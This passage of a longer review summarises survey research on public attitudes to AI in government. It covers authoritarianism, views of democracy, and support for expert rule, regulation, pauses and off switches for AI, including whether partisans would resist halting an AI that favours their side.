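Most British authoritarians who like facial recognition probably would not let AI replace politicians, so acceptance of rule by AI in general is unlikely to explain their approval of police AI. In the survey by Pickering and colleagues, at most about 13% of Britons favoured AI or robots taking decisions for politicians. Even if all of them belonged to the most authoritarian third of the population, only about 40% of that third would be in favour (13 ÷ 33). If supporters were spread evenly across the population, the figure would be 13%. The samples and questions differed, so 40% is only a rough upper limit.

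The British survey also suggests why approval might not carry over to a government run by AI. Authoritarians were most favourable, relative to libertarians, towards AI that would judge suspects, benefit claimants and borrowers. Authoritarianism made no clear difference to views of AI that would check respondents for cancer or care for them in old age, and it made people more negative about cars that would drive them. Most respondents probably didn't expect to be a suspect or a claimant, so they could picture the AI dealing with somebody else, whereas a government run by AI would make decisions about them too.

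People more likely to be subject to these uses of AI were less keen on them. Facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents, compared with 39% of the public overall, and people on low incomes were more concerned about all eight uses. But the uses that authoritarians favoured also involve catching rule-breakers or deciding who deserves money. Authoritarians may therefore like AI that enforces rules, whoever they apply to, and the survey can't separate this from liking AI that judges other people.

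Authoritarians who approve of facial recognition are probably not picturing an AI that replaces the police either. The question didn't specify who would have the final say, but one of the listed concerns was that officers might rely on the technology too much instead of their own judgement, which implies that officers would still be in charge. Authoritarians were also slightly more worried than libertarians that facial recognition would lead to police job cuts (44% against 38%). They worried a little more about jobs in lending too, so this is only weak evidence of a special attachment to human officers. Milella and Cabitza found similar evidence in Italy, where respondents who cared more about respecting authority were slightly less willing to let AI make a criminal judgement.

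No published study seems to have measured both an authoritarian predisposition and willingness to let AI govern. Studies of attitudes to AI in government use other measures. Pickering and colleagues found that people on the right in the UK were more supportive of AI in political decisions, while in Japan the link with ideology was weak or negative. Left-right position reflects economic views as well as a liking for order, so it can't replace an authoritarianism scale. *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence*, a dataset on 1,541 Spaniards, likewise covers political orientation and economic hardship. A grant report from the European Association of Social Psychology (EASP) describes three other Spanish studies of support for rule by AI that measured social dominance orientation (SDO) but not the wish for obedience.

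Researchers could fill this gap by asking people the child-rearing questions, then describing an AI that decides how long offenders stay in prison. They would randomly vary whether the AI is stricter or more lenient than today's judges, and whether a judge can overrule it. If authoritarians support the AI only when it is strict, they want harsh sentences and care little about who imposes them. If they support even a lenient AI once the government has approved it, they are deferring to authority. If they oppose a strict AI when a judge cannot overrule it, they respect the judge's authority rather than the AI's.

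## Beliefs about democracy and distrust of politicians

People can want AI to govern without caring much about obedience or order. Some may think democracy only has to give people what they want, so it hardly matters who makes the decisions. Others may be so tired of politicians that almost any replacement looks better. A German survey gives some support to the first explanation. There is less evidence that disillusionment with politicians makes people turn to AI, although it often goes with wanting human experts in charge.

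### Five views of democracy in Germany

König asked 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 to rate six uses of AI from 1 to 5. In two, AI would be used for routine or complex work in public administration. In another two, it would help ministries or members of parliament with political decisions. In the last two, it would replace politicians by taking decisions for them or by standing in elections, as an AI candidate for mayor had already done in a Tokyo district. Respondents first read about jobs outside politics in which AI could assist or replace professionals, and König asked them to bear in mind that the technology would probably improve. The article came out in November 2022, days before ChatGPT's release, so respondents did not have modern chatbots in mind.

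Routine administration was the only use with an average rating above the midpoint. Support for replacing politicians was very low, with only about 10% of respondents scoring 3 (neutral) or higher.

König also measured how much people agreed with five views of how democracy should work. The last column of the table shows how each view related to support for replacing politicians, after König accounted for the other four views, trust in institutions, ideology, attitudes to AI and several other characteristics.

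| View of democracy | What people who hold it want | Support for replacing politicians with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Many competing opinions, and constant chances to challenge those in power | Lower |
| Populist | Politics that carries out the one true will of the people as directly as possible | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts who use their knowledge to find the best decisions for everyone | No clear link |
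| Post-democratic | Professional politicians who get on with governing and needn't have firm convictions | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Decisions that follow whatever citizens want at the moment, since all opinions are equally valid | Higher |

The liberal-democratic view had the strongest link of the five, though König plots the coefficients without printing their values. For AI in administration and AI that helps politicians, people's views of democracy hardly mattered.

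Suppose 60% of a town's residents want a swimming pool and an AI orders one. A majoritarian relativist would consider the decision democratic because it matches what most residents want. A liberal democrat would ask whether the other 40% had a chance to make their case, and whether residents could reverse the decision next year. A populist might doubt that a machine could know what the people really want.

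Of the five views, majoritarian relativism comes closest to trading human control for agreeable outcomes. But König asked what politics should deliver in general and did not describe any decisions the AI would make. Majoritarian relativists would presumably want to get rid of an AI that ignored public opinion, so their support may last only as long as the AI gives people what they ask for. People with a post-democratic view have a different reason to accept AI. They don't want to be bothered with politics, so they might not notice if the AI started ignoring public opinion.

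### How much the beliefs explain

Everything König measured accounted for 41% of the variation in support for AI in administration, 35% for AI that helps politicians, and 16% for AI that replaces them. Optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of support for the first two uses, but its coefficient was less than half as large for replacing politicians. Views of democracy matter most for this third use, but they account for only part of the 16%, so most of the variation in Germans' willingness to replace politicians is still unexplained.

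An authoritarian predisposition might explain part of the link between the post-democratic view and support for AI. König controlled for left-right position, opinions on immigration and dislike of ambiguity, but not for how much people value obedience. People who value it may prefer to let politicians govern undisturbed and, for the same reason, be more willing to accept AI. König calculated that bias of this sort would have to account for about 45% of the estimated link before the link stopped being statistically significant. That makes the link fairly robust, though a researcher would have to measure both the predisposition and the beliefs to say which matters more.

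König was surprised to find no link between technocratic attitudes and support for AI, since political theorists have often described rule by AI as a kind of technocracy. People who want experts in charge may be picturing humans. The measure of technocratic attitudes is also less reliable because it combines three statements that don't correlate very well. When König used only one of them, or a particular two, the measure had a weak positive link with support for AI.

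The result for populists needs some care too, because König deliberately left anger at politicians out of the populist scale. The scale identifies people who want politics to follow a single popular will, and they may not be the people who vote for populist parties. For example, Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024) found in *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters* that left-wing populists in Europe stood out for wanting scientific experts in government.

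König measured discontent separately, by asking how satisfied people were with how democracy works, how well they thought politicians represented them and how much they trusted five institutions, including parliament and the courts. Only satisfaction clearly predicted support for replacing politicians, with less satisfied people slightly more supportive, though all three measures should have predicted it if disillusion drove people towards AI. Trust gave a similar result when König left out the other two measures.

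The survey may understate the role of dissatisfaction, because opinions of AI can also affect opinions of democracy. Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that believing AI is replacing human workers makes people less satisfied with democracy, according to LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). If so, some people are dissatisfied partly because they fear AI, and they are unlikely to want it in government. Their answers would partly hide any tendency for other dissatisfied people to favour it. Fears about jobs were probably less common in 2022, though, so the effect on König's results may have been small.

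### The sense that society is falling apart

Disillusionment can extend beyond politicians to anomie, the perception that a society's values and leadership are breaking down. In *Enter the matrix*, Dono and Moreno Bella (2024) tested whether anomie leads people to support a "technocracy of AI", in which an AI takes over the government's decisions. In a report for the EASP, they reasoned that people who have lost faith in their leaders' morals may be drawn to an AI ruler because it has no morals that could be corrupted. On this reasoning, an AI would organise society efficiently and leave questions of right and wrong to private life.

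Dono and Moreno Bella ran three studies with a total of 754 adults in Spain, recruited through Prolific. In the correlational study, people who saw more anomie around them were more supportive of rule by AI. In the two experiments, they tested whether anomie was the cause by exposing some participants to a condition designed to evoke it. Support for rule by AI did not change in either experiment.

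One part of anomie was a small exception. Support for AI rose slightly with a sense that leadership was breaking down. But this analysis was exploratory and used a directional test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. Such a test is easier to pass because, when the change is in that direction, it halves the calculated probability of getting the result by chance. A probability of 8% in an ordinary test becomes 4%, just under the usual 5% limit. The exception is therefore little more than a reason to study distrust of leaders more closely.

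The experiments don't rule out a modest effect of anomie either. The three studies averaged about 250 participants. An experiment that splits 250 people into two equal groups would detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations about four times in five, but would miss a difference of 0.2 more often than not. It is also hard to change someone's view of a whole society in a few minutes.

*Perceived social breakdown fuels desire for authoritarian leaders, new psychology study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes research which found that anomie increases support for authoritarianism. *When Lack of Control Leads to Uncertainty* suggests that people who see society breaking down feel unable to influence politics, and that repeatedly failing to influence it leaves them uncertain about how the political world works. A strong leader promises to restore order and certainty. An AI might seem to offer the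 same, but people who want someone to take charge may want that to be a person.

Dono and Moreno Bella also expected the link between anomie and support for AI to be stronger among people who want clear answers and dislike ambiguity, and among people high in social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for hierarchy between groups. They found no clear difference in either case, but they could have missed one, because it takes many more people to show that a link differs between groups than to show that it exists.

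Conservatives were more supportive of rule by AI in all three studies. Spain had a left-wing national government at the time, so we can't tell whether this reflects their ideology or their being out of power. In Israel, the centre-left opposition was more supportive. Feeling powerless can't fully explain this, because Gur and colleagues found that the two camps felt equally able to influence politics.

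### A larger Spanish survey

Dono and Moreno Bella later worked with Miguel Moya to survey 1,541 people, using quotas to match Spain's population by age, sex, region and social class. *Supporting the technocracy of artificial intelligence* describes the data but doesn't analyse who supports rule by AI. It dates the survey to May 24 to June 1, but gives the year as 2023 in one place and 2024 in another. The earlier year is more likely, because the article says several regions were holding elections during the survey, and many Spanish regions voted on May 28, 2023.

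Respondents rated three statements about rule by AI from 1 to 7. One was that parliament "would function better if important decisions were made by artificial intelligence". This statement measures whether people expect better results from AI, which is only one possible reason for giving up control. Someone could agree with it and still oppose handing over the decisions because they think elected people should make them, even if AI would decide better.

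The survey's measure of SDO is much less reliable than its measure of support for AI. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement in a scale also tend to agree with the others, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 0.7. The statements on AI scored 0.82, but the four on SDO scored 0.55. One of those four was "When setting priorities, we should consider all groups", which many people who favor hierarchy might agree with out of politeness.

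Unreliable scales make links look smaller than they are. A standard approximation is:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)*

For SDO and support for AI, the square root of 0.55 × 0.82 is about 0.67, so a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.20. The survey is large enough to detect an observed correlation of 0.08, which corresponds to a true one of about 0.12. Anyone who uses these data could therefore find out whether SDO matters but would underestimate how much. The formula also assumes that the four statements are imperfect measures of the same thing, and no correction will help if they measure different things.

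The measures of economic hardship (financial worry, scarcity and feeling deprived relative to other people) are more reliable, with values of 0.86 to 0.91. The data are therefore better suited to testing whether people struggling financially want AI to govern than whether people who like hierarchy do.

### Rule by human experts

Researchers know far more about who wants human experts to govern than about who wants AI to. *Experts replacing governments?* (Vittori and Paulis, 2024) uses World Values Survey answers from about 145,000 people in 58 countries between 1995 and 2020. The survey asked whether it would be good to have "experts, not governments" decide what is best for the country, and 61% said fairly or very good. Only 10% of König's respondents were at least neutral about AI replacing politicians, although the two surveys covered different countries and worded their questions differently.

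People with little interest in politics were more likely to favour experts, as were people with little trust in their government, parliament and parties. The link with trust was only about half as strong as the link with interest. Distrustful people were more likely to favour experts in Europe and Oceania, but less likely to in North and Latin America. Distrust of the government did not predict support for AI any better in the UK and Japan.

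The strongest link was with what Vittori and Paulis call authoritarianism. Its effect was about three times that of political interest, was in the same direction on every continent, and held equally for left-wing and right-wing people. But they measured it with a single question, which was whether democracies are bad at maintaining order in the earlier surveys, and about the army taking over when the government is incompetent in the later ones. Both versions are about systems of government, not obedience or convention.

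This matters because the question about experts also asks whether someone other than the government should be in charge. A woman whose elected government has just wrecked the economy might say yes to rule by experts and rule by the army out of disillusion, and Vittori and Paulis would count her as authoritarian. The link was stronger in the earlier surveys, where the question criticised democracy outright, as we would expect if part of the link comes from disappointment with democracy.

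*Who wants technocrats?* (Chiru and Enyedi, 2021), a study of nine European and Latin American countries, points to both explanations. People were especially keen to replace politicians with experts if they felt unable to influence politics or held authoritarian values. Perceived corruption mattered somewhat less. Semenova, Dowding and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that support for technocrats rises substantially with perceived corruption in the executive. Both studies covered only human experts, so they don't show whether corruption would be an even stronger reason to prefer an AI, which can't take a bribe.

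It also matters whether people distrust politicians or representative democracy itself. *Public Support for “Alternatives” to Representative Democracy* (Rojon, Pilet and Vittori, 2025) surveyed 1,500 people in each of ten European and Asian countries. Its preliminary finding is that in most of them, support for government by experts comes mainly from cynicism about politicians rather than a general distrust of representative democracy. Someone who thinks politicians are crooks may be happy with elections, parliaments and courts if better people run them. She could want an honest economist as finance minister, whom parliament can question and dismiss, without wanting to hand the ministry to an AI that nobody can question or dismiss.

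### Techno-authoritarians

Some people want both rule by experts and authoritarian rule. In *Techno-Authoritarians and Techno-Populists*, Pilet calls them techno-authoritarians. The "techno" stands for technocracy, not technology, so the label doesn't mean they like AI.

We don't know how many people want both expert government and authoritarian rule. Rojon and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of people in six European countries agreed with authoritarian arrangements such as a strong leader, one-party rule or military intervention, while a majority in almost every country liked the idea of government by experts. If 60% of a population wants experts and 25% wants authoritarian rule, the two groups might not overlap at all, or everyone who wants authoritarian rule might also want experts. The relationship between the two preferences varied across the ten countries they studied. This seems at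 odds with the consistent link that Vittori and Paulis found, though they compared whole continents and used a different measure.

Pilet used a survey, also in six European countries, to ask whether techno-authoritarians are better described as poor, alienated people with little hope that politics will ever help them, or as well-off people who think most voters are too ignorant to choose a government. The abstract doesn't give the answer. If techno-authoritarians turned out to like AI, the answer would matter there too. An alienated person might welcome an AI because it would treat her the same as other people, while a wealthy elitist might welcome it because it would ignore public opinion, and the two would disagree about its decisions on taxes.

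### Democracy scores in 47 countries

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that people in more democratic countries are warier of AI, as we might expect if a commitment to liberal democracy makes people warier. They compared countries' average attitudes, taken from a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with their scores on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 democracy index. The table shows how much each attitude changed with one extra point on the index.

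| What the analysis accounts for | Acceptance of AI | Belief that AI is trustworthy | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.133 | −0.173 | −0.179 |
| Age, sex, education and national income | −0.066 | −0.104 | −0.093 (uncertain) |
| All of these and knowledge of AI | −0.046 | −0.068 | −0.044 (uncertain) |

When democracy is the only factor in the analysis, acceptance of AI is 0.67 points lower in a country that scores five points higher on democracy (5 × 0.133). With all the other factors included, the difference shrinks to 0.23. The two results marked as uncertain are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

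These questions were about AI in general, including whether people would rely on its output or share information with it. They did not cover letting AI make public decisions.

We also can't infer from the pattern what kind of person accepts AI. In an invented example, country A is poor and undemocratic, and country B is rich and democratic. Half of A's people are committed to liberal democracy, compared with 80% of B's.

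| Share who accept AI (invented data) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People committed to liberal democracy | 64% | 42% |
| Everyone else | 56% | 32% |
| Whole population | 60% | 40% |

The more democratic country is less accepting of AI, but within each country people committed to democracy are more accepting than others. A researcher who inferred individuals' views from the bottom row alone would get them backwards, a mistake called the ecological fallacy. It is a particular risk here because the democracy index mostly measures institutions, such as elections and civil liberties, and many people live under institutions they didn't choose. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions by officials may mind unexplained decisions by AI less, but they would need data on individuals to test this.

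In the example, the gap between the countries comes from something that makes everyone in country A keener on AI, and income is an obvious candidate. Someone in a poor country who lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor may compare an AI's diagnosis with no diagnosis, while someone in a rich country compares it with her doctor's. Democracies tend to be richer, so income could make it look as if democracy reduced acceptance. In the real data, the link with acceptance is half as strong once the analysis includes national income, age, sex and education. Kiss and Rosa-García added all four at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to income.

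The drop doesn't prove that income is the real cause either. If democratic institutions help to make countries rich, and wealth makes people more cautious about AI, then accounting for income removes part of democracy's own effect. Rich countries with little democracy, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, help to separate the two explanations. Kiss and Rosa-García found that the link survives when these two countries are excluded along with China and Egypt. A few unusual countries therefore didn't create the link, but the check leaves out some of the best cases for telling income and democracy apart. With only 47 countries and as many as 11 variables, the analysis has little information left to separate them.

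The survey's use of online panels might also affect the results, if panel members differ more from the general population in poor countries than in rich ones. Accounting for education and knowledge of AI should remove some of this difference, but people who like AI use it more, so their knowledge may partly result from liking it.

Kiss and Rosa-García cite a smaller European comparison by Pham and colleagues, which covered 4,004 people in eight countries. People living in flawed democracies had a better opinion of AI than those in full democracies, and they also trusted their governments more. This raises a problem for the idea that people turn to AI because they distrust those who govern them.

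## What this means for support for oversight and shutdown

People who would let an AI make a decision may still want someone to be able to overrule it or switch it off. In American polls from 2026, large majorities wanted the government to keep AI under human control, and most voters supported slowing AI development in some way. But pollsters rarely ask about a particular system or say who benefits from its decisions. These majorities may therefore include many people who would object to switching off an AI that serves them well.

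### Four measures and what they cost

The public may have to decide whether to support four kinds of measure. Regulation and human review of individual decisions are mainly oversight measures, which let people inspect, contest or correct what an AI decides. Pausing or banning the development of new AI and halting a system already in use are shutdown measures.

How much a person would lose from human review or a shutdown depends on the decisions he expects under each. The cyclist in the street-closure example expected an AI deciding alone to side with him in 80 cases out of 100, and a system with an official's review to side with him in 50. Suppose the city already lets the AI decide alone, and officials working without it would also side with him in 50. He would then expect 30 fewer favorable decisions out of 100 whether the city added review or shut the AI down.

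| Measure | What happens | Cost to the cyclist (invented data) |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | An official can reverse each decision | 30 of his 80 wins, and some delay |
| Regulation | The city must test the AI and publish its errors | Little, unless the rules change its decisions |
| Pause or ban on development | Companies stop building more powerful AI | No wins now, but perhaps a better system later |
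| Halt to a system in use | Officials take over from the AI | 30 of his 80 wins, and the disruption of changing back |

The cyclist can support a pause on AI development, since it wouldn't undo any street closures, and still fight anyone who tries to switch off the city's AI. His answer to a poll about pauses would therefore be a poor guide to whether he would oppose a shutdown. A patient who hopes that a future AI will find a cure for her illness could lose a great deal from a pause, but she would lose nothing from shutting down the planning office's AI.

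People can also have human review without giving up much. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 81% of Americans wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together, even if the AI was proven more accurate. A patient who wants both keeps the AI's accuracy and adds a second reader. When Horvath and colleagues had people weigh human involvement against accuracy and cost in decisions on visas and parking permits, it counted for much less.

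### Who wants AI regulated

Regulating AI often means choosing between making it safer and developing it faster. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, put this choice to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". The proposals also varied in whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

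People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. There were eight possible proposals, and the two in a pair were never identical, so each proposal had seven possible rivals. Three of those shared its aim, and the aim could make a difference only against the other four. Dividing 12 by four-sevenths gives a gap of 21 points, which means that when one proposal aimed for safety and the other for innovation, respondents chose safety about 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but a government that put innovation first would still have many supporters.

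People preferred safety in all seven countries, although the gap in China could be due to chance. In China, Germany, the UK and the US, people preferred government rules to company rules. Brazilians slightly preferred company rules, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favor government rules more than people on the right, but ideology made no clear difference. People who thought AI was risky and unpredictable, and expected it to affect them personally, put more weight on safety.

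Ideology did matter in an American survey from May 2021, before ChatGPT. O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 adults and found that conservatives saw less benefit in AI and were less supportive of using it. Yet they were also less supportive of having the government regulate it. Doubts about AI therefore don't automatically turn into support for rules, perhaps because some people doubt the government even more. (British authoritarians were also somewhat less keen on laws about AI, but they liked several of its uses.)

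Despite their general wariness, the American conservatives supported autonomous weapons and AI that predicts where crime will occur more than liberals did.

The two studies may disagree because Lundgren and Tallberg analysed ideology across seven countries together, which could hide a divide that exists only in the US. They also asked whether AI "requires regulation", without naming the government as the regulator.

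O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more supportive of using it, but their optimism had little to do with whether they wanted the government to regulate it. This suggests that people can like what AI does and still want to control it. In a more recent survey, however, optimists were less likely to want more regulation, although many still did. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% thought there was too little regulation of AI, compared with 43% of those who expected AI to have very positive effects. Both surveys asked about AI in general, so respondents weren't weighing a rule against a system that was helping them.

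### Pauses, bans and off switches

Americans have worried throughout 2026 about how fast AI is developing. In an October poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% said it was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also gave high priority to the economy and the environment. Respondents could call all of these important because they didn't have to choose between them. When voters did have to choose, they leaned towards worrying more about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*.

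The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about shutdown measures in more detail for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It ran the survey on June 10 and 11, 2026, using online panels that people choose to join.

| Position | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% | 84% | 83% |
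| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |

Support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe depended heavily on the alternative. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could therefore cite the same poll to report that either 63% or 21% of voters want to stop the development of more powerful AI.

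The 86% support for an off switch is less informative than it looks, because the question only asked people to agree or disagree, while most of the institute's policy questions included the best objection to each option. It also didn't specify how the switch would work, who would control it or when they would use it. The institute explains that governments could restrict the specialised chips that AI needs, cut off access to a particular model or limit its abilities, or shut down the power and networks of data centres. Switching off a whole data centre might also stop a hospital's AI, so people who support a switch could still disagree about whether to use it in most cases.

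People can want both an off switch and AI that governs. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters aged 18 to 34 favoured the switch. In the Heartland poll, 41% of those aged 18 to 39 would have let AI control most public policy. If both figures held for the same group, at least 15% of that group would want both (74 + 41 − 100). This estimate is rough because the polls covered slightly different ages and took place seven months apart.

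Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also found support for stopping some kinds of AI development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported support in September for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill's sponsors, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, are both on the left, so naming them in a question could change the answers. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Someone who understood "pause" as a short delay could agree with the majority in all three polls.

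Support was much lower on a question that covered AI already in use. In June 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked Americans whether to stop the "development, training, and use" of powerful AI systems immediately and forbid them for the time being. Among people who had not read anything about AI beforehand, 29% agreed. That fits the idea that people mind losing the AI they have more than giving up AI that doesn't exist yet. But the proposed ban was unusually drastic, and opinion may have changed in the two years before the later polls.

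### What warnings do

People who already rely on an AI system may see the risk of losing control of it only when someone describes it. Wuttke and colleagues tested such descriptions in the UK for tax, bail and welfare. For each subject, participants read one of five texts. These described an all-human process, the benefits of AI, AI with little meaningful human review, a government that had become dependent on AI, or an AI whose decisions nobody could trace.

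The table gives average answers across the three subjects, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, with dependence | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, with decisions that are hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, with decisions nobody can explain | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits made people trust the government more but feel less in control. They may have reported more trust partly because they had just read that AI made decisions more quickly, and one of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes quick and good decisions.

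Spelling out the risks lowered trust and increased people's sense of losing control. That sense increased most for tax, where it was about 1.5 points higher than in the all-human version. For welfare, trust was clearly lower than in the all-human version only when nobody could explain the decisions. People may have been more forgiving there because, in the all-human versions, they trusted the government less on welfare than on tax and bail.

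Opinions on using AI changed too. After reading the all-human version, 45% wanted the government to use more AI. Only 23% did after reading about the benefits, perhaps because many felt the text already described enough AI. After reading any one of the three versions with risks, about two-thirds wanted less AI.

The dependence version is the most relevant to shutdown. In the text on tax, the government has laid off many of its human auditors. The AI then makes systematic errors on self-employed people's returns, and nobody left has the expertise to find the cause or go back to checking returns by hand. The government could still switch the AI off, but it would have no working tax office afterwards.

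People can suspect that a government depends on AI without being warned about it. In a pre-test, Wuttke and colleagues asked 301 other people how strongly they agreed that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. The average was 3.3 out of 7 after the all-human version, 4.1 after the benefits version and 4.8 after the version about dependence. Promoting an AI system's benefits may therefore also convince people that halting it would be too disruptive.

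Trust was about a full point lower when people read about the risks as well as all the benefits than when they read about the benefits alone. But the texts with risks also described a system that worked worse, with errors that nobody corrected or suspicions that nobody could check. Readers may have been objecting to bad results as much as to losing control, so the drop in trust doesn't show that warnings about control would stop people from trading it for better results.

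The benefits were also ones almost anyone would welcome, such as faster refunds and more consistent bail decisions. No participants read that the AI would favour their side. People who expect an AI to do so may discount a warning, much as Germans misread a table about AI when its figures clashed with their attitudes.

### Whether fear produces restraint

People who were afraid of AI wanted slightly more of it in the military, according to a survey reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). If warnings work by making people afraid of AI, we would expect frightened people to want less of it. The survey covered 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US in January 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys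 enemy units without human intervention.

Each extra point of perceived risk, on a scale from 1 to 7, was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI. The risks included unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and threats to humanity's existence. The association was stronger for perceived benefits, at 0.45 points of support for each extra point, and for a hawkish view of military force, at 0.17.

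People did care about human control. The system that kills without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, though only the UK's average rating was below the midpoint, at 3.89. Even for this system, support rose with perceived risk about as strongly as it fell with moral objections to such weapons.

Jungherr and colleagues had expected perceived risk to lower support, but it went with higher support. They suggest that some people fear AI because it is powerful, and so want their own military to have it in case an enemy does. Others may think AI brings both large benefits and large dangers. The link could also come partly from people who choose high numbers whatever the question. The researchers had also expected confidence in the international order to lower support, but it went with slightly higher support.

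If the first explanation is right, restraint is harder to achieve, because each side's fear gives it a reason not to stop first. The same could happen within a country if voters think the other party will use AI whatever their own party does. But in a poll reported by Fox News in December 2025 (Balara, 2025), eight in ten American voters chose a careful approach to AI over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

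People can also support both a weapon and a treaty that limits it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw more risk in AI cared more about safety, and that the preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare. Fear may therefore lead people to support rules that bind both sides but oppose rules that would stop only their own side. No experiment has tested this with AI in party politics.

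### When the AI serves one's own side

People may change their minds about a shutdown rule once they know who would lose from it. Suppose another cyclist cares a great deal about street closures and gives agreement a weight of 12 and human control a weight of 6. Before the city introduces an AI, he expects to agree with half of its decisions. His average agreement is 0, so the AI scores 0 and the officials score 6, and he supports a rule that would return decisions to officials if the AI goes wrong. A year later, he has agreed with 80 of the AI's 100 decisions. The AI now scores 7.2 (12 × 0.6), more than the officials' 6, and he opposes using the rule.

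Many voters might do the same, since most of those in Graham and Svolik's experiment stayed with their own party's candidate when he took an undemocratic position. The Federal Reserve experiment and the study by Liu and Moore suggest that politics also affects how willing people are to rely on AI. If halting an AI means giving the job back to an opponent, its supporters have reason to resist both because they like the AI's results and because they don't want the opponent in charge.

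Those who expect support for shutdown to last can point out that it crosses party lines. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 89% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 84% of those who voted for Donald Trump wanted an off switch. In a YouGov poll from May and June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. The Annenberg survey found that 53% of Republicans thought there was too little regulation.

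However, both sides should agree on a rule as long as neither knows which side it will hurt. The parties already disagree about some details. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

A second experiment on election campaigns is better evidence that partisans can put principle first. In June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues told some of 4,451 Americans that Democratic candidates were using AI to deceive voters, and told others the same about Republican candidates. In a third group, which received no information, 28% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans wanted to stop AI immediately. Among Democrats, support for stopping it rose after they read about the deception, even when their own party was responsible.

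Neither Democrats nor Republicans thought less of their party after reading about their own candidates. Stopping all powerful AI would also have taken it away from both parties, so Democrats weren't being asked to give up an advantage that Republicans would keep. Few people would defend deception by their own side as a good result, but many might defend an AI judge that gave the sentences they wanted.

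The table shows which links in the argument researchers have tested.

| Link | Tested? |
|---|---|
| People are more open to AI when it would replace an opponent | Yes, for the Federal Reserve |
| People are more willing to act on an AI's finding that suits their politics | Yes, but by comparing people with different politics |
| Describing the risks of delegation makes people want less AI in government | Yes, in the UK, with no political side involved |
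| People are less willing to stop all AI when their own party gains from it | Yes, and Democrats were more willing |
| People are less willing to halt a particular system when they like its decisions | No |
| Leaders can change people's willingness to halt a system | No |

### Cues from leaders

Most voters have never had to decide when to shut down an AI system, so they may adopt the opinion of a politician they trust. Political scientists call this cue-taking. If one party's leader defended an AI system and the other's attacked it, support for shutting it down could split along party lines within weeks.

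Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown, while Trump has opposed one because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Concern about the speed of AI was still bipartisan in their October poll, and 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. His opposition may still have had an effect, since Republicans might have been even more worried without it. Few people thought that either party was better at handling AI, which suggests that voters don't yet see it as one party's issue. Their opinions could therefore be easier to change once the parties take clearer positions.

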